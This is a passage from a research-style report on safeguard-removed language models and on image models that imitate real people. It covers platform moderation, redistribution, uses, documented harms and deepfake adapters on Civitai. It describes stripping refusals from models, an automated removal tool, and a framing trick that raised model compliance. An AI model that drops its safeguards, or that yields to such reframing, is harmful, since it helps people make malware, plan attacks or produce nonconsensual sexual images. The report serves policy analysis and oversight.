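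However, the formula also treats removal as final. People who have downloaded a model can upload it again, especially if they are warned before it is removed. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that after Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, users organised to save the models and re-uploaded them elsewhere. Ordinary malware also comes back. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a malicious repository that reappeared on the platform under a new name, with the same code, soon after its removal.

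### The account that disappeared

After 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest redistributor's profile and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face, including its 936 copies with safeguards removed. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed them. The loss lowered the average from 2.4 copies per original to about 2.1.

10a Labs says that copies of the account's conversions survive elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many. This is probably true for popular models. For instance, both this account and the largest redistributor had converted the model that the company commissioned. But if the account had made the only small version of a less popular model, people with ordinary laptops would have lost access to that model until someone converted the original again. Searching the hub for other copies of the same 936 models would show how often that happened.

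Even when every copy of a modified model is gone, someone can often make a close substitute. The original model is usually still public, and an automated tool may need only minutes to remove its safeguards. The substitute might differ in quality, but the ability to make one limits what any platform can achieve by deleting files.

### Copies on other platforms

Hugging Face cannot remove copies on other platforms. Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms for the 11,598 models on their list and found 3,826 (33%) on at least one. OpenCSG had 2,473 of them, ModelScope 1,670, Kaggle 83, John Snow Labs 78 and WiseModel one. These counts add up to 4,305 because some models were on more than one platform.

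Many smaller platforms copy models from Hugging Face to make their collections more attractive, so much of this spread may not involve anyone trying to evade a ban. Whatever the reason for the copying, if OpenCSG deleted every model on the list, at least 1,353 of them would still be on one of the other four platforms.

The researchers matched models by author and name, so they would have missed renamed copies. But their list includes official base models that never had safeguards, and a platform has ordinary reasons to copy those. The 33% may therefore be too high or too low for models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed.

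The team reported its findings to all six platforms, including Hugging Face. OpenCSG and WiseModel promised to improve their services. OpenCSG's promise matters much more, because WiseModel had only one of the models.

### What do Hugging Face's rules forbid?

Hugging Face's content policy bans, among other things, sexual content involving minors, non-consensual sexual content and the publication of private information, according to *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* by ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms. Another clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, prohibits content designed to gain unauthorized access to computers and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", which can mean deleting the content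 or suspending the account.

None of these clauses mentions removing a model's refusals. Lin and colleagues consider uploading models modified this way a violation of the policy, but that depends on a broad reading. If the clause means that a model "attempts to generate" malicious code whenever it would write some on request, thousands of repositories break the rule, and official base models without safety training might too. On a narrow reading, the clause covers a model advertised for hacking but not a general chat model that no longer refuses requests.

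Other clauses give Hugging Face broad discretion. ConductAtlas notes that the platform can moderate content outside the listed categories, without defined criteria. The ban on spam includes "excessive bulk activity", which might cover accounts that upload thousands of conversions, but it would equally cover accounts that convert only harmless models. Another clause requires uploaders to reduce the risk that their content could generate terrorist material or sexual material involving minors, though ConductAtlas' index describes this as a duty for Australian users.

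Hugging Face has generally preferred to limit its intervention in disputes over models. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) described consent as a core value and said that the company tried to resolve conflicts between users and uploaders, "intervening only when necessary". Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a user who reports a repository chooses a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and that the report opens a public discussion. Everyone can then see the complaint and the uploader's answer. The discussion also alerts people who follow the model that it may be removed, which gives them a chance to save a copy.

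Lin and colleagues say that moderation depends on user reports. Hugging Face's head of communications gave a slightly different account in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, saying that staff are always working to identify violations, including those that users report. The platform also scans files automatically for malicious code, according to the Australian regulator eSafety's page *Hugging Face*. This scan protects people who download a model, but it doesn't test what the model will write.

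Lin and colleagues estimate that installing a model for testing takes at least ten minutes. At that rate, a single machine would need about 52 years to install the 2.75 million models that Hugging Face hosted in March 2026, but only 85 days to install the roughly 12,000 safeguard-removed models in the 10a Labs census. A hundred machines could install those 12,000 in less than a day. Larger models would take longer, and running the tests would add more time. Still, the time required is not a convincing reason to leave openly labelled models unchecked. A better objection is that if Hugging Face began removing them, their makers would stop labelling them.

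### How does Hugging Face enforce them?

On 11 November 2026, the newsletter Transformer reported that the platform had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many similar ones online. In July, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated missing safeguards. He questioned how Hugging Face was applying its policy to them. His count relies on uploaders' labels, so it shows how many models the platform could easily find but doesn't measure how many would help an attacker.

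Removing models one at a time would have little effect on the total. The security company ThreatDown counted 822 new self-labelled models in April 2026, up from 75 in July 2025. At April's pace, uploaders would replace 6,500 models in about eight months. ThreatDown also counted 22 million downloads of more than 6,000 such models in 30 days, though automated systems may account for many of those downloads.

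Enforcement has also been inconsistent for other kinds of model. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported that Hugging Face treated models imitating two presidents differently. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) summarises a test in which seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nudes without any attempt to bypass safeguards.

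Hugging Face can remove content on a large scale when the violation is obvious. In late November 2026, criminals used 175 accounts to create 3,501 pages advertising fake game cheats that installed password-stealing software. The security company JFrog reported the pages, and Hugging Face had disabled them by the time TechRadar published *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. GitHub, which hosted linked repositories, was still investigating, although it had taken down about 500 from an earlier wave. The decision to disable the pages was easy because they had no lawful use. Since Hugging Face evidently has the capacity for large removals, its restraint towards models with their safeguards removed seems to reflect a choice or an unresolved question about what the policy means.

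### Has Nvidia's purchase changed anything?

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. American justice authorities are examining the purchase. It had not closed when Jeff Boudier, who is responsible for Hugging Face's products and growth, told the French site Clubic that it changed nothing for users. Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA* also describes Nightwatch, the platform's new security agent, which watches for break-ins at paying business customers but does not look for harmful models.

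The written policy has not changed either. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* shows a text dated 10 April 2025 and records no change up to the latest capture on 21 October 2026.

In October, the publication Hive Security reported that Hugging Face had removed a modified version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, for violating the content policy. Hive Security stressed that nothing linked the removal to Nvidia, according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*. This may be the same removal that Transformer reported. Either way, one case is not enough to suggest a stricter approach.

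The purchase may still increase the number of copies. Qazinform quotes bloggers who urge people to download open models while they can, preferably in 4-bit versions, which take up less space. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that the platform would not disappear. Anyone who followed the bloggers' advice now has a private copy that no platform can delete.

### GitHub and Ollama

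GitHub mainly hosts code, so its rules affect the tools and applications around a model more than the weights. GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* bans projects that are designed for, or encourage, the use of language models to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. GitHub considers each project in context, including how its makers have configured and marketed it.

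This rule concerns a project's purpose, so a program that removes refusals from language models breaks it only if the project also promotes one of the three banned uses. The tool that automated the process in late 2025 was released on GitHub. Hugging Face's clause on malicious code is broader as written, because it covers what content generates as well as what its makers intend. In practice, the two may lead to similar decisions. The model that Hugging Face removed was marketed for cyberattacks, and GitHub also considers marketing.

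Ollama has its own model library, which Hugging Face doesn't control. When 10a Labs did its research, the library included a popular family of models with their safeguards removed, so Ollama tolerated at least some such models. Removing the same models from Hugging Face would not have affected people who already used Ollama's copies. 10a Labs collected its data on models from Hugging Face, so it has no figure for how many other safeguard-removed models are in Ollama's library.

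Many applications built on models with their safeguards removed rely on Ollama, so a change to what its library offers could affect many new applications. Programmers could still get the same weights elsewhere, though.

### Are redistributors the best place to intervene?

10a Labs calls redistribution the main bottleneck in the supply of safeguard-removed models. Removing the three largest redistributors' copies would eliminate 4,205 compressed models, while removing the models of three typical producers would eliminate three originals. Redistributors also convert models into a form that is practical to run on an ordinary computer. Some of them take requests, so a platform could ask them to decline certain ones.

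The case is weaker for producers as a group, but not for every producer. The producer with 192 originals made under 6% of all originals, but about 22% of the compressed copies come from them. Removing such an account's new models before anyone converts them might prevent more copies than deleting a minor redistributor's collection later. How well this would work depends on how soon people convert new models after release, which 10a Labs doesn't report.

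The main objection to suspending redistributors is that they also serve lawful users. The bulk converter has published more than 26,000 models, so suspending it would take down at least 25,000 others along with the 364 that have had their safeguards removed. People need converted models for ordinary reasons, such as keeping patients' records on a local machine.

The argument is harder to judge for the biggest accounts. According to 10a Labs, 80% of the largest redistributor's output and 74% of the second-largest's was safeguard-removed models, which would make them very different from a general conversion service. But these percentages are doubtful because 10a Labs also gives 6% for the bulk converter, when 364 out of 26,000 is only 1.4%. If it made a similar mistake for the largest redistributor, that account may have converted far more ordinary models than the table indicates.

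Some people have lawful uses for models with their safeguards removed. A company that runs a cybersecurity training range has published one on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff ran into excessive refusals in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that the guardrails on American models hindered the defence and that the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model. That model had not had its safeguards removed, so the episode shows only that defenders need models that refuse less.

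Platforms could avoid most of the harm to lawful users by removing particular conversions and leaving the redistributors' accounts open. For example, when Hugging Face removes a model for breaking its rules, it could also delete the copies whose metadata names that model as their parent. Redistributors who wanted to keep their accounts would then have a reason to stop converting models the platform had banned. But some would leave out the parent's name, and Hugging Face would first have to decide which originals break its rules.

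A redistributor is also easy to replace. Conversion takes a single command, and there are about a thousand other redistributors. But a new account would lack the old one's reputation, followers and system for handling requests, which may be what kept users coming back. Since many people seem to take whatever is easiest to install, even temporary inconvenience could reduce use. But it would do little to stop a determined person, who can convert an original at home.

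On the current evidence, removing redistributors' copies would probably reduce casual access for a while, but nobody has shown how long the effect would last. Researchers could study this using the disappearance of the account with 936 copies. They could compare the models that the account had converted with similar ones it had not, and check how soon other accounts replaced the copies and whether total downloads fell.

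## Who uses safeguard-removed language models, and for what?

The most visible uses of safeguard-removed language models are chat without refusals and sexual fiction. Fewer people use them for security work, and some use them for crime. Nobody has counted the users, because these models run on private computers where developers can't see what people ask, as NPR noted in a report republished by WXXI News. Researchers have instead counted software projects, websites and forum advertisements. These counts show what people offer, but provide much less information about who uses it or what happens as a result.

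### What do programmers build?

10a Labs searched GitHub for applications built on safeguard-removed models. It searched for 59 model names, 37 terms for kinds of application and 21 topic tags, ran additional searches in Chinese and Japanese, and looked through the projects of particular accounts. It kept 1,643 of the 44,705 candidates because they used a safeguard-removed model, recommended one or had one as their default.

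General chatbots made up 37% of the projects, cybersecurity tools 16%, and document-processing programs another 16%. Sexual role-play and storytelling accounted for 92 projects, under 6%. Nine projects were dedicated malware generators.

Most of the projects seem to have a small audience. Together they had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a like), an average of seven each. More than a third of those stars went to 109 projects, all built on one producer's models. But star counts may not include people who use an application without visiting its GitHub page. For example, 110 projects mention the messaging service Telegram, where people can talk to a model through a bot without installing anything. One popular bot could reach more people than hundreds of abandoned projects.

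The census also undercounts projects in other languages. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, and this limit cut off the results for common Chinese, Japanese and Korean terms.

### How many of the projects are malicious?

10a Labs classified 411 projects (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both lawful and harmful purposes. It reports no harmless category, so a program that summarises a lawyer's files on her own computer would be classified as ambiguous at best.

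The definition of "malicious" covers projects designed for hacking, fraud or malware, and those whose content specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It could therefore include a tool for testing a company's defences with its permission, which is also designed for hacking, or a chatbot that merely advertises that it answers everything. If each project has only one category, the security tools, malware generators and sexual applications add up to 358, so at least 53 of the 411 malicious projects belong to other categories.

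As in the company's census of models, a language model did the sorting and nobody checked its decisions. Suppose it recognises a share s of the malicious projects and wrongly flags a share f of the others. If it labels a share q as malicious, the true share is

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

If a classifier labels 25% of projects malicious, and it finds 90% of the malicious projects and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the true share is about 19%. If it wrongly flags 20% of the others, the true share falls to 7%. If it finds only 70% of the malicious projects and wrongly flags 2% of the others, the true share is about 34%. Without a measured error rate, the 25% is only a rough indication.

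Lin and colleagues studied a smaller collection and got a very different result. They searched GitHub for the names of models on their list and found 1,045 projects. Two security professionals spent seven days reading the documentation and code, and agreed that 229 used models without safeguards. Most of these were harmless programs for running a model at home. Only 14 (6%) counted as malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling.

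The human review makes Lin and colleagues' classification more reliable, but it doesn't show that 10a Labs is wrong. The two groups searched differently, and 10a Labs included projects that appeared later. They also disagree about what counts as malicious. Lin and colleagues count erotic role-play as a cybercriminal activity, although sexual fiction about adults is lawful in many countries. Without it, the share they classify as malicious would be close to zero.

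### Websites and underground forums

Lin and colleagues also looked for websites that let visitors use these models. Starting from seven directories of AI services, they found 188 sites that appeared to offer unfiltered text. They identified the models behind 65 of those sites from settings pages, user discussions and network traffic, and 52 of the 65 used at least one model on the researchers' list. The models behind the other 123 sites remain unknown, so the true number may be higher than 52.

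Of the 52 sites, 43 offered something the researchers considered malicious. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and the other 33 counted only because they offered sexual role-play or stories. Visitors to these sites weren't necessarily using altered models. Some models on the list never had safeguards to remove, and 71% of the sites also offered closed models or models with safeguards.

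The apparent purpose of these models depends heavily on where researchers look. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from Lin and colleagues and the last from 10a Labs:

| Purpose | Makers' descriptions of 11,598 models | 52 websites | 1,643 GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat or unfiltered content | 44% | 29% | 37% |
| Adult role-play | 30% | 71% | 5% |
| Adult storytelling | 20% | 15% | 1% |
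| Hacking or security | 4% | 19% | 16% |
| Document processing | – | – | 16% |

A model or website can have several purposes. Role-play is so common among the websites partly because two of the seven directories list only sexual chatbots. GitHub attracts programmers, who are more likely to build security and document tools. The model descriptions may be the best guide to what makers intend, but thousands of them are for compressed copies and often repeat the original model's description.

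Lin and colleagues looked for evidence of criminal interest on three underground forums. They narrowed 16,106 listings to 32 that involved models without safeguards. Twenty promoted applications for erotic role-play, malicious code or hacking. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to the criminal chatbots on sale.

Thirty-two is a small number, but the method would miss many sellers because the researchers searched for model names. A seller has good reason to hide the name of a model that customers could download for free. Even some ordinary services hide model names. One companion website renamed its two altered models, which concealed their origin. Conversely, an advertisement may describe a product that works badly or doesn't exist.

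The twelve instructional posts suggest that some forum members wanted to run these models themselves. Anyone who followed the instructions would no longer need to buy anything, so use could rise while advertisements fell. Neither Lin and colleagues nor 10a Labs traced a listing or project to a victim.

### Why did easy installation matter more than choice?

Of the 1,643 GitHub projects, 499 (30%) use the long-established family of altered models in Ollama's library. Only 109 use models from the producer with 192 originals, many more than most producers made. 10a Labs attributes the difference mainly to how easy the older family is to install through Ollama. This suggests, as did the growth in applications before late 2025, that programmers did not need a larger supply of models.

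Convenience is especially important for an application because both the programmer and everyone who later installs the program have to get the model running. A one-line instruction that works on most computers saves the programmer from answering questions about file formats and memory. That alone can be a good reason to keep using an older model when better ones exist.

But the older family has other advantages. It has had more time to build a following, and its creator has published 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face. 10a Labs also found projects partly by searching for model names, which favours well-known models. Although 43% of the projects mention Ollama, some may use it to run a model file from elsewhere. A fairer test would compare how often programmers adopt similar models before and after Ollama adds them to its library.

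An old model can be enough for a harmful application. One GitHub user maintains a hacking assistant with 201 stars and a malware generator with 25, both built on the same older model from this family. 10a Labs describes such projects as conventional applications made malicious by their prompts, connected tools and interface.

### Paid services

People who can't run a model at home can pay for access. Of the 52 websites that Lin and colleagues studied, 19 sold subscriptions, 18 sold credits and 15 were free. Almost half of the sites used at least one model whose licence restricted commercial use.

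The companion website with the renamed models charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. It had over 14,000 active users according to its Discord server, but the researchers found only 183 accounts whose owners said they had paid. At the lowest price, 183 simultaneous subscribers would bring in about $3,700 a month. The real number of paying users is probably higher, since few customers announce such a purchase.

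Some companies also pay for new models. One commissioned a model from a well-known hobbyist producer and sells access to 144 models for text, images, video and audio, including mainstream closed models and several it markets as uncensored. It charges 20 cents per million input tokens for its general unfiltered model and 50 cents for one designed for role-play. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use either the company's service or the commissioned model, including coding assistants and at least one imitation of a criminal chatbot.

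A Californian start-up founded in 2025 almost exclusively sells language models with their safeguards removed. Around the end of August 2026, it launched a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, with its refusals removed. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company promotes it for offensive security work that other models refuse. The company told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, and they can't produce images or video.

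The start-up claims that removing refusals leaves the model's other abilities unchanged. But *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article on terrorist misuse that presents tests by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, notes that altered models can perform measurably worse than the originals, and that the result is especially uncertain for the largest models. A customer would need to test both versions on the same work to check the start-up's claim.

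The same article warned that a company could host an altered version of a very large model for anyone with an account. This would remove the main practical obstacle to using such models, which is that they are far too big for home computers. The start-up's launch a few weeks later showed that companies are willing to sell this kind of access, whether or not GLM-5.3 is as capable as the best closed models.

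However, the operator of a hosted service can keep records, refuse certain requests and close accounts. The start-up offers a moderation layer that customers can configure, and is working on ways to prevent violence. But according to SC Media's summary of a TechCrunch report on the launch, the start-up had not introduced robust identity checks. Without them, a service can't easily stop someone whose account it has closed from opening another.

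### What harm has been documented?

Several reports describe people who say they have used altered models for harm, or want to. NPR, citing the non-profit Counter Extremism Project, reported that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. On a cybercrime forum, a user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended the tool that automates their removal. Neither case establishes that an altered model helped anyone commit a crime, because the first rests on an anonymous person's claim and the second shows only an intention.

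The companion website more closely links a known altered model to harmful use. Lin and colleagues identified the site's models from user discussions. They also cite press reports, based on hacked data, of prompts describing child sexual abuse. The site had rules against such material and began to remove it, but some users got around the rules. But the site offered several models, and Lin and colleagues don't report which one answered the prompts.

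The evidence that people have used AI in real attacks is better. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. These totals cover AI in general, so they don't measure harm from altered models. They also don't show how many of the deaths would have happened without AI.

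Two well-known cases from 2025 involved models with their safeguards in place. Las Vegas police said that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel on New Year's Day had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. In July, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that got its commands from an ordinary Qwen coding model hosted through Hugging Face. An attacker may not need an altered model if the request looks innocent. In Tech Against Terrorism's tests of 27 models, changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

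The lack of a clear link in these reports is only weak evidence that altered models do little harm. Investigators can request a hosted chatbot's records from the company that runs it, but a local model may leave evidence only on the user's computer. Prosecutions also come months or years after the conduct, as *Guardrails Under Test* points out, and the tool that made altered models so common appeared only in late 2025. A strong case would need the model file and dated prompts from a seized device, and evidence that the suspect acted on the answers.

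Experts disagree about how attractive these models are to terrorists. Sceptics argue that generative AI makes existing work more efficient without transforming it, and that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. *Guardrails Under Test* accepts most of this but argues that an altered model on a private computer meets those criteria, and has the further advantage that no company can see it or withdraw it. This argument is convincing for people who already know how to run a model, but everyone else will find a familiar chatbot on a phone simpler, which may be why such chatbots keep appearing in the known cases.

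### Do users have good reasons?

The clearest complaint is about needless refusals. When Anthropic released its closed model Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers said it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology, according to Gizmodo. But Gizmodo calls removing safeguards altogether a reckless response. Users can instead choose an unmodified model that refuses less, as Hugging Face did when it was under attack in July. That won't help people whose legitimate work needs answers that almost every developer has trained its models to withhold.

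Security researchers are the main example of people who use these models. The start-up's co-founder told TechCrunch that defenders must be able to imitate attackers to "move as fast as possible". Noam Schwartz, whose company tests AI models for safety, agrees that altered models can help with security research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter of the counterterrorism centre NCITE adds that police could use them to simulate attacks. Critics reply that attackers can use the same service. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared the models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm.

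Security companies are divided over altered models, according to SC Media. Some find them useful for simulating advanced attacks, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models for that purpose. Security researchers told NPR that companies using the best closed models to find and fix flaws may still have an advantage over attackers using open ones. Altered models therefore seem more useful for imitating an attacker than for finding flaws.

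Sexual and violent fiction is probably a much more common use, judging by the makers' descriptions. A writer who wants a convincing murderer or an explicit love scene has an ordinary reason to avoid refusals, and a story about adults need not harm anyone. The companion website shows why critics still worry. A model that never refuses will not refuse requests for sexual material about children either, so any limit has to come from the person or company running it.

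Privacy is a weaker argument for removing safeguards, because a doctor who wants to keep patients' records off a company's servers can use any open-weight model, including an unmodified one. The doctor may also want a model without safeguards if the records trigger refusals, for instance because they describe abuse or drug use. 10a Labs doesn't say how many of its document-processing projects had this problem, or how many used whichever model was easiest to install.

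Some researchers study altered models, and others use them to produce data. Lin and colleagues found 55 collections of harmful text generated by language models, and the makers of 11 said they had used models without safeguards. People can use such collections to train filters that recognise abuse or other models that produce it.

The developer of the tool that automates safeguard removal told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent, and he is preparing ways to keep his tool available if platforms ban altered models. His argument is strongest when a model's refusals serve a government's interests. For example, the second most-liked model on Lin and colleagues' list is a version of DeepSeek's R1 that an American search company retrained to answer questions censored in China. It is much harder to see how refusing to help with a bomb or a fraud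 entrenches anyone's power, but the usual methods of removing safeguards take away both kinds of refusal at once.

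## How did shared image models come to be used against real people?

People began modifying image models at scale in late 2022, several months before hobbyists had good language models to work with. By the end of 2024, users had uploaded about 34,000 models that imitate identifiable people, nearly all of whom seem to have been women, to Civitai, a hub for image models. Civitai banned such models in May 2025, the month it lost its credit card processor. Thousands of the banned models reappeared elsewhere, and newer editing tools can alter a photograph of someone without a model made to imitate that person.

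### Why did image models come first?

Image models were small. The first version of Stable Diffusion had about one billion parameters, or roughly 2 GB at 16 bits per parameter, while the smallest LLaMA language model had 7 billion. Image models are also easier to improve by trial and error, because a hobbyist can judge a picture at a glance but has to ask a language model many questions to tell whether it has improved.

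LoRA adapters, small add-on files that change a base model's output, then made each modification quick and easy. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) cite makers who needed as few as 20 pictures of a person, and a tutorial that advertised a finished adapter in 15 minutes on a consumer computer. That time may be optimistic, since the tutorial was promoting its own method, but most hobbyists could spare even a whole evening.

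Makers uploaded almost 2,400 models tagged "Celebrity" to Civitai in December 2024, while the 10a Labs census found an average of 89 original safeguard-removed language models a month on Hugging Face between January 2024 and October 2025. The difference may be because an adapter that imitates one person is useful only for making pictures of that person, so each new target needs a new file, whereas a single language model without safeguards can serve everyone who wants one.

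Civitai gave people who made these models an audience. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that by November 2024 the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month. It had also raised more than $5 million from investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Uploaders tag their models so that users can search for a style, a character or a person. Users can like a model, tip its maker in "Buzz", a site currency that costs a dollar per thousand, and post paid requests for models that don't exist yet. The site also had a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models, which *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) criticises for rewarding the practice.

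### How many models imitate real people?

Hawkins and colleagues, all at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted models of real people on Civitai, examined a smaller set of models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, and compared the two sites' rules with what the sites hosted.

The count covered every Civitai model whose maker had tagged it "Celebrity". These 34,439 models had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 each, and 80% were tagged as LoRA adapters. The count depends on makers using the tag correctly, but Wagner and Cetinic got almost the same result from a different label. In January 2025 they found 33,804 adapters marked as models of a "person of interest", 15% of all adapters on the site. The two counts largely cover the same models, so adding them together would count many models twice.

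A fairly small group of 2,804 accounts had uploaded at least one such model, and one account had uploaded 975. Tips can't have been much of a motive, because all the models together had received about $1,500 in Buzz, or four cents per model.

The term "celebrity" was used loosely. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 46 imitated people who work in film or television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in adult films and 13 internet personalities. But more than a thousand models in the full collection had tags referring to Instagram, and one imitated a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. If 20 pictures are enough to make a model, anyone who has posted that many publicly could be a target.

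For the closer examination, the researchers searched both sites for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names. (Flux is a newer family of image models from Black Forest Labs.) They left out rarely used models, then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 to see which were meant to imitate a real person:

| Base model and site | Models examined | Models of real people | Share |
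|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 | 14.5% |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |

About 96% of the models of real people imitated women, and these received 98% of the downloads of such models on Civitai. The researchers judged gender from names, and the figure covers only models that people used fairly often. The figure is still convincing because 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models also imitated women. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* reports that many of the most popular models targeted people from China, Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

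Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and by December 44% of new Flux adapters on Civitai imitated a real person. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump to Flux's better pictures and to how easily people can adapt it. This probably explains part of it, but makers also had to produce new Flux versions for people they had already imitated, so the number of people targeted may have grown more slowly than the number of models.

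The number of these models meant for sexual images is harder to determine. Only about 12% of the hand-checked models of real people had names that suggested it, mostly because they imitated adult performers. On Civitai, 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% had the tag "nude". Makers had good reason to be discreet, because Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but not the models that could produce them. A maker who advertised such a model with ordinary portraits was within the rules. In a few descriptions, makers nonetheless admitted that the model tended to produce nudity. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they can't say what the other models produce. They found no mention of the depicted person's consent on any model card they examined.

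### How did internet subcultures shape the tools?

Wagner and Cetinic studied the origins of Civitai users' habits. They collected records of 40.6 million images and 231,252 models from late 2022 to the end of 2024, along with the training captions for some of the models.

Training an adapter on pictures requires a caption for each one, and most makers let software write the captions. Among the 40,000 most downloaded models, the researchers could identify the captioning software for about 11,000. More than 70% of adapters matched the vocabulary of a large imageboard for anime fans, while 14% matched the main alternative, whose terms cover subjects such as artists and art movements. The imageboard's tags include many sexually explicit terms and comparatively few words for nature or art history. Programmers trained captioning software on these tags and built it into popular training programs,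 so people who may never have visited the imageboard use its vocabulary.

About half the models with readable captions had at least one tag from the imageboard's sexual categories, 5.6% had terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors, and 2.1% had a term for rape.

This is strong evidence that a subculture shaped the tools, but weaker evidence that it led people to target real women. Almost a third of the models on Civitai are tagged "anime", and an anime vocabulary is the obvious choice for captioning them. Among models of real people, 42.6% had captions with imageboard tags, well below the share among all models. Someone who sets out to imitate an actress also chooses her before any software writes a caption.

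Some popular full-sized models have a sexual bias. The researchers prompted the ten most downloaded ones with only the word "woman" or "man". Most of the women in the resulting images were naked, while many of the men wore professional clothes. Stable Diffusion itself showed a milder bias. The test was small, with only two prompts and ten models, but it suggests that users may get sexual images without asking for them.

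Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of Civitai's images rated not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Elsewhere in the study, they count any picture rated above the mildest of five levels as unsafe, which includes revealing clothes and mild gore. If they used the same definition here, the 80% includes more than pornography. They suggest a feedback loop in which makers add popular sexual tags to get noticed, which makes such content seem more normal. People who wanted explicit pictures may also have gathered on Civitai because most commercial services refuse to make them. Both explanations could be true, and the study can't separate their effects.

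### What did people pay for?

In late 2023 Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users describe what they wanted and offer Buzz for the best result. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many of the early requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a private person with no significant online presence.

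Ghosh and colleagues, from Indiana and Stanford universities, collected 4,847 requests posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 61% asked for an adapter and 30% for finished images. Users had awarded a prize for 84% of the requests. A paid request for an adapter can do more lasting damage than a request for one picture, because other people can keep reusing the adapter.

The researchers found 323 requests (6.7%) to imitate real people, of which 290 were for women, 32 for men and one for a non-binary person. A language model, GPT-4.1, picked out likely cases, and a person checked them. Only 24 of the 323 were explicit, but this is probably an undercount. GPT-4.1 rejected the most explicit pictures, so for requests with explicit examples the researchers gave it only the title and description. It would have missed any of these that identified the target only in a picture.

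The most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of these requests, compared with 49% of explicit requests in general. In four cases the requester claimed to be the person shown or that person's spouse. One of the four made this claim only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. Civitai had no reliable way to check such claims.

Civitai put a notice on many requests for real people, saying that only work-safe images were allowed and that the person could ask for removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-explicit requests but only 58% of the explicit ones, so about ten explicit requests had none. The 14 explicit requests that had the notice are more troubling, because they stayed online even though they broke the rule stated in the notice.

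### What happens to the people imitated?

These studies count models and requests, so they don't show how many people were harmed. Wagner and Cetinic write that the consequences of a published sexual fake range from a nuisance to suicide or murder, depending on the victim's circumstances. The sources they cite for the worst outcomes concern sexual extortion and a father who killed his daughter over her TikTok videos. Those cases show how dangerous sexualised images can be for some women and girls, but not how often shared image models lead to such outcomes.

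Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had some experience of one. These surveys cover fakes made by any method, including simple phone apps. Nobody has worked out what share comes from models on public hubs, which would be difficult because people run downloaded models on their own computers.

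Private individuals are especially hard to count. Wagner and Cetinic used three language models to identify the people imitated and kept a name only when the models largely agreed. They identified 8,243 individuals, and actors were the largest group. But a language model can recognise only people who appear in its training data, so the method misses former partners, classmates and colleagues. These people are also less able to pay for help in getting pictures removed. A public image model of someone's face takes away some of their control over how they appear, even if nobody uses it to make a sexual picture, and many victims will never learn that the model exists.

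### How did Civitai come to ban these models?

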